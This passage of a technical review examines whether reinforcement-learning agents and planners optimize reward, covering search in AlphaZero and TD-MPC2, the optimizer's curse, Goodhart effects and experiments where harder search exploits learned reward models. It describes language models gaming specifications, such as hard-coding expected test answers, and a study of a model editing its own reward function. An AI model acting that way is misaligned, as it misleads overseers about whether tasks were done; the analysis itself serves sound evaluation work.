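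Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns much like AlphaZero. AlphaZero's policy network is 693 Elo points weaker than the full program, so it would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. The "value network only" version still does some planning, because it chooses a move by scoring the few dozen positions that the legal moves lead to. It beats the policy network in both programs.

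Newer networks depend less on search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a later Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy alone. The paper reports a 5–0 win over a human rated above 2100, which is weak support for that claim because grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. In Go, the open-source program KataGo plays like a weak professional without search. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), 512 simulations per move add about 1,762 Elo points, which puts it more than 600 points above the best human.

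These numbers don't settle the argument. The networks are very skilled without search, as Turner argues, though much of that skill came from imitating earlier searches. But search accounts for nearly all of the full program's wins over its own policy network. Neither side has proposed a way to measure what share of the "optimization" comes from search.

Gwern's point about long searches holds in principle, but real searches are short. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second in chess, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). With about 35 legal moves in each position, checking every continuation for only five moves by each side would take more than 1,000 years. AlphaZero can look much further along a few promising lines, but it uses its networks to choose those lines. For MuZero, even an endless search would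 only find the best plan according to its learned model, which may differ from the real game.

Other participants in the debate point out that planners usually query a learned value function, so they optimize its predictions. With enough training, these predictions might approach the true expected return, but this is hard to guarantee when the environment keeps changing, there are too many actions to explore, or mistakes have permanent consequences. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in TD-MPC2 by comparing the predicted value with the average return over 100 episodes in which the trained policy acted without the planner. The prediction was 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with 4 action dimensions and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61. Describing the humanoid system as optimizing reward, rather than predicted value, would mislead an assessor.

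### A trained policy that tracks reward

Gwern also argues that Turner's conclusion can fail for model-free policy gradients, using the example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The left machine pays 1 and the right pays 0. A simple network with no input learns through REINFORCE to choose left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the machines, it keeps choosing left and earns nothing.

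Suppose the engineer instead uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, feeds it the history of its rewards, and occasionally swaps the machines during training. REINFORCE now favours a network that detects a swap. Even with frozen weights, this network will choose the wrong machine a few times after a swap and then change to the other one. It responds to reward while it runs, although nobody wrote a planner.

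Suppose the good machine pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that they swap before each turn. After a long run of payouts from the left machine, an ideal gambler would be 98.7% sure that it is the good one. One failure would lower this to 94.0%, a second to 79.0%, and a third to 48.6%, so the gambler should change machines after three failures in a row.

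*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains why a network might learn to do this. A recurrent network trained on many such problems can learn to implement its own reinforcement learning algorithm, and it approximates the ideal gambler if it is flexible enough and training finds the best solution. An experiment in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) resembles gwern's example, although its network modified itself instead of learning through REINFORCE. The network adapted after a swap when it received its past reward as an input, but failed to adapt without that input.

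So Turner's first step can also fail without a planner, because an engineer can give the network its reward as an input. It is harder to say whether such a network "optimizes" reward. A one-line rule, "change machines after three failures in a row", would behave much the same without predicting reward. Gwern similarly argues that an engineer could replace the trained network with a simple rule of this kind. An assessor can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system contains the network or the rule.

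### Optimizing reward and gaming a specification

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often find ways to score well without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that hard-codes the answers its unit tests expect. Many people call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that Turner was wrong. Turner replied that the term covers two different behaviours.

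In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function, or search at run time for the input that a particular reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended solution that happens to earn high reward, such as the program that returns the expected answers. Turner says the 2022 essay concerned only reward optimization and that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming.

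As evidence, Turner cites an experiment, published by Anthropic in 2024, that gradually led a Claude model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, but this is evidence only about tampering by one older model. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for the other kind of reward optimization, in which a system chooses actions because they score well, since different motives can produce the same action. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motives either, because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do the task well, or may be imitating texts about AI.

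Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. A language model learns what reward is from its pretraining data, before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning may strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. This weakens the third step of the original argument.

An assessor can tell whether a planner optimizes predicted reward without guessing at its motives. Best-of-n searches at run time for the answer that a particular reward model scores highest. This is one of Turner's examples of reward optimization, although 16 answers is a weak search. The language model that writes the answers may have no tendency to seek reward, because a separate program chooses among them. That program can also select an answer that games the specification by accident. If 2% of a model's answers cheat and pass the tests, and all the rest fail, the program will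 return a cheating answer 28% of the time with 16 candidates and 87% of the time with 100.

### A test in five questions

An assessor can avoid much of this dispute by asking more specific questions:

1. Does any part of the system score candidate actions while it runs?
2. What computes the score: a reward model, a value function, a verifier or a combination?
3. How many candidates compete for each decision?
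4. How much performance does the system lose without the search?
5. If someone replaces the evaluator, does the behaviour change at the very next decision?

You can usually answer the first three questions by reading the code. If the code is hard to follow, a log of how often the system calls each network per action may be enough. A system that just runs a policy calls it once per action, whereas TD-MPC2 scores about 3,000 action sequences before acting.

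The log should cover unusual situations as well as routine ones. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) describes a version of TD-MPC2 that runs up to about four times as fast by planning only when the current state looks unfamiliar and otherwise following a policy. An assessor who tested it only on familiar states could easily conclude that it never plans.

#### Removing the search

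To answer the fourth question, the assessor turns off the search and lets the system's own policy act. With best-of-n, this means setting n to 1. Goh and colleagues did this with TD-MPC2 on 103 simulated control tasks. They also trained a separate small policy to imitate the planner:

| Benchmark | Planner | TD-MPC2's own policy | Policy trained to imitate the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, movement tasks (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
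| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks (success) | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite, simulated muscles (success) | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2, robot-arm tasks (success) | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The DMControl result is the clearest. The margins of error in the other three groups are wide, about 50 points for ManiSkill2, so differences there may be partly due to chance. The drop in performance also depends on which policy replaces the search. In MyoSuite, the planner beats one policy by 22 points and the other by 5.

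A system can be a planner even if it loses little performance without planning. In Meta-World, TD-MPC2 chose every action by its score, although its own policy would have done almost as well. The loss can also be different in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on a few mazes of a Pacman-like game and tested it on mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that.

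#### Replacing the evaluator

The fifth question distinguishes systems that look alike from the outside. A planner, such as the drawer planner in the first section, should change its next action before it receives any new reward. The recurrent network in the bandit example changes only after several disappointing rewards, and an ordinary policy doesn't change until someone retrains it.

A system that plans by maximizing predicted reward can fail to adapt when the reward in its environment changes, so this failure doesn't show that a system isn't planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, and PlaNet, which plans by searching for actions with the cross-entropy method at every step. The task had two goals, worth 4 and 2. After each agent had learned the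 task, the researchers lowered the first reward from 4 to 1 and gave the agent new experience only close to that goal. An agent that planned well would then have headed for the second goal from everywhere else, but neither system did.

Both systems failed because they hadn't learned the new rewards properly. While their training data still contained old experience, the reward model kept overrating the first goal. Clearing the old data let the model learn the new reward at that goal, but it forgot the rewards elsewhere. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same failure in standard versions of both systems. The test therefore measures how well a system relearns as well as whether it plans. Replacing the evaluator by hand avoids this problem.

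The replacement has to include the value function as well as the reward model. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), MuZero adapted to changed rewards better than a simple model-free method but fell well short of an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues suggest that its value function was part of the cause, because training updates it only for situations that the agent visits. With TD-MPC2, an engineer who replaced only the reward model might see little change, since the old value function can supply nearly all of the score. A partial replacement can also hurt performance. In a small grid world, two planners with outdated estimates mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, while a model-free agent kept walking to the old goal and collected its reduced reward.

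### The test applied to seven systems

| System | What scores candidates when it acts | Candidates | Loss without search | Effect of replacing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | nothing | none compared | no search to remove | none until retraining |
| AIXI | expected total reward over all computable environments | every possible course of action | everything, since it has no policy to fall back on | immediate |
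| AlphaZero | value network, or the actual result where the tree reaches the end of a game | every legal move, with about 80,000 positions a second in chess | 693 Elo points in chess | immediate, but the old policy network still steers the search |
| MuZero | value function, plus a reward model in Atari | 50 simulations in Atari, 800 in board games | about 10% of the score on the median task, 45% in 9×9 Go | partial if the value function stays the same |
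| Dreamer | nothing | none compared | no search to remove | none until retraining |
| TD-MPC2 | reward model for three steps, then value function | about 3,000 action sequences | 32% of the return on DMControl, almost nothing on Meta-World | small if the value function stays the same |
| Best-of-n language model | reward model or verifier | n answers | the difference between n answers and one | immediate, within the range of answers the model writes |

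A PPO policy and Dreamer don't optimize predicted reward when they act, at least not through any identifiable component. A PPO policy with a memory and access to its own rewards could still behave like the recurrent network in the bandit example. AlphaZero, MuZero and TD-MPC2 optimize a learned prediction, and in each the value function matters most. Turner and gwern could both accept that description of AlphaZero and still disagree about whether to call it optimizing reward.

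The answers can also change while a model's weights stay the same. A language model trained with PPO belongs in the first row when it writes a single response, but moves to the last row when a company draws 16 responses and returns the one with the highest score. An assessor should therefore test the complete service users receive, including any program that chooses between the model's responses.

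## Why harder search finds the evaluator's errors

An evaluator can be right about most candidates and still be wrong about the one the planner chooses. As the planner considers more candidates, the top score rises, and the error in that score is likely to grow.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that a client who follows this advice should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are correct on average.

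In the simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so on average the client expects 0.85 and gets 0. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

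*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. Let A be the chosen option and B the truly best one. A's estimate is at least as high as B's because A was chosen, and A's true value is no higher than B's because B is the best. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so A's averages zero or more.

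Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 from their original 0.22. It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If a reward model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner still makes the right choice.

### More search, half the predicted gain

Candidate plans usually differ in quality, so a more realistic example has to include both real differences and errors. Suppose that a plan's true quality is its true return on a scale where the average plan gets 0, and that it follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator's error is an independent standard normal, and the score is the sum of the two. The planner draws n plans and executes the one with the highest score:

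| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Each score is the sum of two independent standard normals, quality and error, so its standard deviation is √2. The expected highest score is therefore √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.03, 1.77 and 2.83 for the last three rows. Quality and error have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum, so each accounts for half of a high score on average.

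The fraction of the predicted gain that the planner gets depends on the size of the error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates with normally distributed quality and errors. The winner's true advantage is its measured advantage multiplied by the share of score variance that comes from real differences. The planner gets 80% of the predicted gain if the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, and 20% if it is twice that of quality.

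*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it to control something. In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

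This effect makes a planner's predictions too optimistic, but it doesn't necessarily make its choices worse. In the example, halving every score would make the predictions right on average, and the planner would still choose the same plan. The true quality of the chosen plan rises with every increase in n, so more search is worthwhile if there is computation to spare.

### A rare flaw

Now suppose that 1 plan in 500 contains a flaw that the evaluator misreads. Its true quality is −5, but it gets a score of 10, which ordinary plans practically never reach. If the planner draws even one such plan, it executes it. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.998ⁿ:

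| Candidates (n) | Chance of drawing a flawed plan | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 3.2% | 2.73 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 12.0% | 4.12 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 40.1% | 6.40 | −0.81 |

With 256 candidates, for example, the planner has a 59.9% chance of getting an ordinary winner worth 2.00 and a 40.1% chance of getting a plan worth −5. The average true quality is therefore 1.20 − 2.01, or −0.81. It peaks at 1.08 with about 24 candidates and falls below zero at around 160. The score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

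The curve turns down because more search improves an ordinary winner only slightly but makes a flawed winner much more likely. Going from 128 to 256 candidates adds about 0.17 to the quality of an ordinary winner and raises the chance of a flawed one from 23% to 40%.

Frequent replanning adds a further risk. With only 16 candidates per step, a robot that makes 150 decisions scores 2,400 plans. If the flaw is equally common at every step, the robot has a 99% chance of acting on a flawed plan at least once.

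Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A designer may have learned the relationship from too little data, or the relationship itself may change. For instance, a normally accurate wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. In the plan-scoring example, quality rises with the score for all ordinary plans, so they give no evidence of what happens at a score of 10.

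Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal and adversarial forms. In the causal form, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Reward tampering is an example. In the adversarial form, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The losses in the table come from picking the highest score and require neither form.

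### Why the shape of the error matters

Whether more search helps depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A normal distribution has a light tail, or far end, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Take two plans, one of quality 1 and one of quality 0, and a bar that their scores must clear. The better plan needs an error one unit smaller to get over the bar. This table shows how many times likelier it is to succeed than the other plan:

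| Bar | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 4.1 | 1.03 |

In this example, the Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exponentially, has a standard deviation of 1. For the power law, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

With normal error, the better plan's advantage grows as the bar rises. With Laplace error, the advantage stays constant, so further search eventually stops improving true quality. In the running example, the winner's quality would level off at about 1.41 if this Laplace error replaced the normal error. With power-law error, the better plan has almost no advantage at a high bar, because errors above 100 are nearly as common as errors above 99.

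*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same three outcomes for best-of-n when true quality has upper and lower limits and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum with normal error, levels off with Laplace error, and eventually returns to that of a random candidate with heavy-tailed error.

#### The heavy-tail theorem

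Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result without requiring limits on quality. They write the score as X + V, where V is true quality and X is the error, and consider a system that accepts only candidates with a score of at least t. As t rises, the average true quality of the accepted candidates returns to the average over all candidates, so selection achieves nothing. This holds under four conditions:

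- V has a finite average.
- X and V are independent.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If two independent errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. Formally, for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

The proof asks which values of V could lie behind a very high score. It divides them into four regions using a boundary h, which grows with t but much more slowly:

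1. V lies far below zero, under −h. Such plans are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
2. V lies between −h and h. The error has to supply nearly all of the score. Its tail is so flat that every plan in this region has almost the same chance of passing, so selection hardly changes the mix.
3. V lies between h and t − h. Both quality and error have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error.
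4. V lies above t − h, so quality supplies nearly all of the score. This almost never happens, because V has the lighter tail.

Nearly all accepted plans therefore come from the second region, where their average quality is about the same as without selection.

With light-tailed error, the opposite happens. Kwa and colleagues show that the average quality of accepted candidates rises without limit as t grows if X and V are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0. Normal error meets the last condition, which is why more search always helps in the first version of the running example.

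Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In most runs, they gave quality twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in scores came from real differences in quality. With normally distributed error, the winner's quality kept rising with more candidates. In five of the six cases with moderately heavy-tailed error, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, search never helped noticeably.

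*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when the evaluator's error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring candidates.

#### Light tails are not enough

These theorems assume that the error doesn't depend on quality. Real errors probably do, and then even normally distributed errors can make harder search counterproductive. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the evaluator is perfectly accurate except on middling plans, those with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a very high score almost always belongs to a middling plan with a large error. As the search gets harder, the winner's average quality therefore falls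 back toward zero.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the case where every answer is either right or wrong, treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. With a few answers of each kind, the best right answer usually wins. With about 27 of each, the two expected maximums are equal, and beyond that the wrong answers' expected maximum is higher. Yano and colleagues prove that whenever scores are normal and wrong answers have the wider spread, the chance of picking a right answer approaches zero as the number of answers grows, however large the difference in means.

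The error from the rare flaw also depends on the plan's quality, so it is worse than independent heavy-tailed error, which only brings the planner back to the average plan. With enough candidates, the planner in the flaw example would almost always execute a plan worth −5.

Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions of two language reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 responses from a chat model, which suggests light-tailed error. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that strong optimization against small reward models reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's error depends on the true quality of the response, although the reward models in that study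 may also have had heavier tails. A normal-looking distribution of scores is therefore not enough to show that more search is safe.

### What average accuracy misses

Developers often describe an evaluator by the share of pairs it ranks correctly. In the running example, this share is 75% without the flaw and 74.7% with it. A test on 2,000 random pairs couldn't detect this difference, because its standard error is about one percentage point. But at n = 256, the flaw lowers the planner's expected true quality from 2.00 to −0.81.

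An evaluator can be accurate on average and still make large errors on the highest-scoring plans, which harder search is more likely to select. The chance that the winner is among the top-scoring 1% of possible plans is 4% with 4 candidates, 15% with 16, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Gui and colleagues also simulated errors that were larger for worse candidates. In one case, the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n selection still gave worse results as n grew. In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, learned reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels, but harder search cut true return by up to 76%.

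Better statistical methods don't solve this problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate on average and well calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the average outcomes. Its data come from randomly assigned treatments, and it can be checked against separate data. Yet the model recommends the strongest treatment, which has no effect.

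A test with few candidates also can't show what happens with many. Gui and colleagues found that, with real reward models, best-of-n seldom got worse as n grew, and only on programming tasks, but these tests had only 32 answers per question. In their simulations, results with one heavy-tailed error were still improving steadily at 512 candidates, although their theorem implies an eventual decline. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

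Checking winning plans is far more informative than checking typical plans. In the flaw example, an assessor who examines 300 random plans has a 55% chance of seeing no flawed ones. An assessor who examines the winners of ten searches with 256 candidates each has a 0.6% chance of missing the flaw. The searches have to be as large as those in the deployed system, because an assessor who examined ten winners from searches with 16 candidates would miss the flaw 73% of the time.

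## Measuring exploitation of a learned reward

A planner can do badly even with an accurate evaluator if its world model is wrong, its horizon is too short, or all its proposals are poor. A test for evaluator exploitation has to distinguish it from these other causes. Bakshi and Bose did so with simulated robots by running the same planner with a learned reward and with the true one.

### The experiment

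The planner is the MPPI controller from the drawer example in the first section. Gentle search uses a temperature λ of 3, and hard search uses a λ of 0.01. The planner's world model is an exact simulator, so if the planner does well with the true reward and badly with the learned one, the learned reward is the cause.

The learned rewards came from comparisons between pairs of short recordings, with labels from three sources:

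- Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs for each of two walking robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Their choices matched the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs.
- A program that imitates a fallible person labelled up to 2,000 pairs for each of three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window. It matched the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs.
- Bakshi and Bose each labelled 300 of the drawer pairs, and one of them also labelled 300 plate pairs. They watched two clips side by side in random order and could answer "can't tell". When they did choose, they matched the true ranking about 97% of the time.

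They trained five small networks on each set of labels and ran each network from two starting positions, giving ten runs for most results and 20 for the main ones. They also ran the imitation policy by itself and a version of the planner that gives all 256 noisy plans equal weight. The equal-weight version shows how much the added noise hurts performance before any selection.

### What harder search did to true return

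| Task and labels | Imitation policy | Equal weights | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic pairs | 898 | 852 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human pairs | 898 | 852 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic pairs | 1,111 | 1,051 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

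With the learned reward, hard search gave a lower true return than gentle search in every row. It also did worse than the imitation policy, which needs no reward. The worst result came from the most accurate labels, the 300 human-labelled drawer pairs. The imitation policy always opened the drawer, but search using the reward learned from these labels left the drawer shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below. Pooling both people's labels didn't help.

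The Hopper row shows why the true-reward control is necessary. Hard search scored 146 points below the imitation policy with the learned reward and 106 points below it with the true reward. Without the control, a tester might blame the reward model for the whole 146-point loss. The robot tends to fall over later than the planner's 20 steps can show, so the planner picks plans that end badly even when it uses the true reward. The remaining 40-point gap between the learned and true rewards is within the margin of error.

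More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic pairs, hard search scored 948 on the drawer, above the imitation policy's 898, but only 319 on the plate. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels.

Temperatures aren't comparable between tasks with different reward scales, so Bakshi and Bose also plotted true return against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the results fell close to a single curve. On the two walking robots, true return peaked where this square root was about 1, which is roughly the divergence from spreading the weight equally over the best quarter to third of the plans. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, true return fell from the start.

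### Why 97% accuracy gave no warning

Developers usually check a reward model on labelled pairs held out of training. The human-label drawer model agreed with the labels on 97% of these pairs, the best result of any model in the experiment, but it was the worst one to plan with.

Part of the explanation lies in the pairs that the person couldn't tell apart, 55 out of 300. Training treats each of these as a tie and pushes the two scores together. Bakshi and Bose retrained the model on versions of the same 300 pairs:

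- With every pair in its true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 randomly chosen pairs removed, it also succeeded in 6 of 10.
- With the 55 undecided pairs removed and the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer.

The undecided pairs therefore carried information that the planner needed. The labelled recordings include both good attempts and very noisy ones, which are easy to tell apart, but the planner compares 256 proposals that are all variations on one plan from one starting point. A reward model can be right about almost every recording and still be unable to rank such similar plans. Even with every pair in its true order, the arm failed in 4 of 10 runs, so 300 pairs were probably too few.

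A more useful measurement is the correlation ρ between predicted and true return across the planner's own proposals. For mild search, Bakshi and Bose show that

gain in true return ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · √KL

where σ is the standard deviation of the proposals' true returns. The gain is relative to the average proposal. This formula predicted how true return first changed with search to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. The drawer model with 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 88% but a ρ of only 0.07. The Hopper model looked poor on its labelled data, with a correlation of 0.08 for single steps, but its ρ on proposals was 0.66. At a KL divergence of 0.1, the formula gives the Hopper planner a gain of 0.3 standard deviations and the drawer planner a gain of 0.03.

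Selection also has to make up for the noise in the proposals. Adding noise to the imitation policy's plan lowered its true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations in most settings, and selecting with the learned rewards recovered only part of that loss. Search helped on the window task because the noise lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations there, while selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0.

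### When the score rises and when it falls

Bakshi and Bose also compared the reward model's scores for the episodes the robot executed under gentle and hard search. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the score rose sharply under hard search while true return fell. In what looks like a case of extremal Goodhart, one recorded episode shows the arm lifting its hand into a corner that the training data never covered and staying there because the model gave that corner a high score.

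On the plate, and on the drawer with human labels, both the score and the true return fell. The planner kept choosing plans with high predicted scores, but it then replanned, and the resulting episode scored worse than under gentle search. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse in a system that replans at every step. They offer both explanations as interpretations and have not proved either.

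If the score falls as the agent searches harder, a tester can treat that as a warning without access to the true return. A rising score may be real improvement or exploitation, and only an independent measure of the outcome can distinguish them.

Unfamiliar states aren't enough to cause exploitation. On the window task, the robot was mostly in states outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped.

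The effect also persisted after two changes that made the setup more realistic. Bakshi and Bose first replaced the exact simulator with a world model learned from recorded data. Hard search with the true reward still beat the imitation policy, scoring 1,013 on the drawer. Hard search with the learned reward scored 650, compared with 842 for gentle search. They then trained a reward model on camera images with the same 500 drawer labels. Its held-out accuracy was 87%, almost the same as before, but hard search opened the drawer in 1 run out of 10.

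### Results from other robots and from driving

All of these experiments used small networks on simulated tasks, and the human labels came from two people. The checks with a learned world model and with images covered only one or two tasks. Larger systems show the same problem in some cases and clear gains from search in others.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, tested two evaluators on a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. In 1,000 recorded situations, they drew up to 64 candidate actions, had each evaluator choose one, and measured how far that action was from the one a human demonstrator had taken. With V-GPS, an older value function, this error grew beyond 8 candidates. With their own verifier, trained on 20 million comparisons, the error at 64 candidates was 21% lower than without selection. The test favours their verifier, because its training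 labels used the same distance measure and came from the same dataset. On a physical robot, though, the verifier raised success from 35% to 60%, while success with V-GPS was 30%. Each figure comes from 40 trials.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar gain. Using a verifier to choose among sampled actions raised the success rate on three real tasks from 44.7% to 67.3%. The verifier was trained only on whether whole attempts had succeeded.

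In the kitchen experiments by Yuan and colleagues, selection neither helped nor hurt much. In a second test, with 64 decision points and 16 candidates at each, random selection succeeded 50.2% of the time, selection by a learned value function 51.6%, and selection by a perfect evaluator 59.4%.

The clearest driving evidence comes from Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. They used the cross-entropy method to search for trajectories near the one that an existing planner had chosen, and scored the results on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real driving logs. One planner, DrivoR, scored 54.6 without search. This table shows what happened with three different evaluators:

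| Evaluator | What it was trained to score | DrivoR after search |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | trajectories from a generator | 56.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | a fixed list of trajectories | 40.1 |
| GTRS-A | a fixed list of trajectories | 24.7 |

With DrivoR's evaluator, search improved all seven planners tested. The two evaluators trained on fixed lists of trajectories look strong in standard ranking tests, but search takes the planner to trajectories outside those lists. A simpler test would have revealed the problem, because the score had already dropped to 38.2 when GTRS-A only ranked DrivoR's existing proposals, without search. Even with the best evaluator, one planner's score peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Search also made the result worse than the original plan in 21% to 35% of scenes, depending on the planner.

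Driving also has pairs that are hard to tell apart, since two trajectories a few centimetres apart can get opposite labels if one of them crosses the edge of the road. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, point out that a good planner proposes few such borderline cases, so its evaluator has little chance to learn from them. They generated extra training examples on both sides of the boundary, which raised scores of about 90 by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

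### A rising success rate can hide exploitation

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of exploitation that true return alone may miss. A simulated robot was trained to open the middle of several drawers using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

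Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failed attempts had achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

This experiment trained a policy and didn't involve a planner, but the same mathematics applies to planning. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β). MPPI weights its plans in the same way, with λ in place of β. Under mild optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. Before training, wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the formula predicts that training will make them more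 common.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, score all the attempts, and compare each group's average score. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

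### How to run the test

1. **Choose the measure of true return before looking at any scores.** It must not depend on the evaluator. In simulation, this can be the true reward or the state of the objects. On a real system, it may have to be a person's judgment of each completed run. Record the types of failure as well as the success rate, including outcomes that resemble success, such as the right action on the wrong object.

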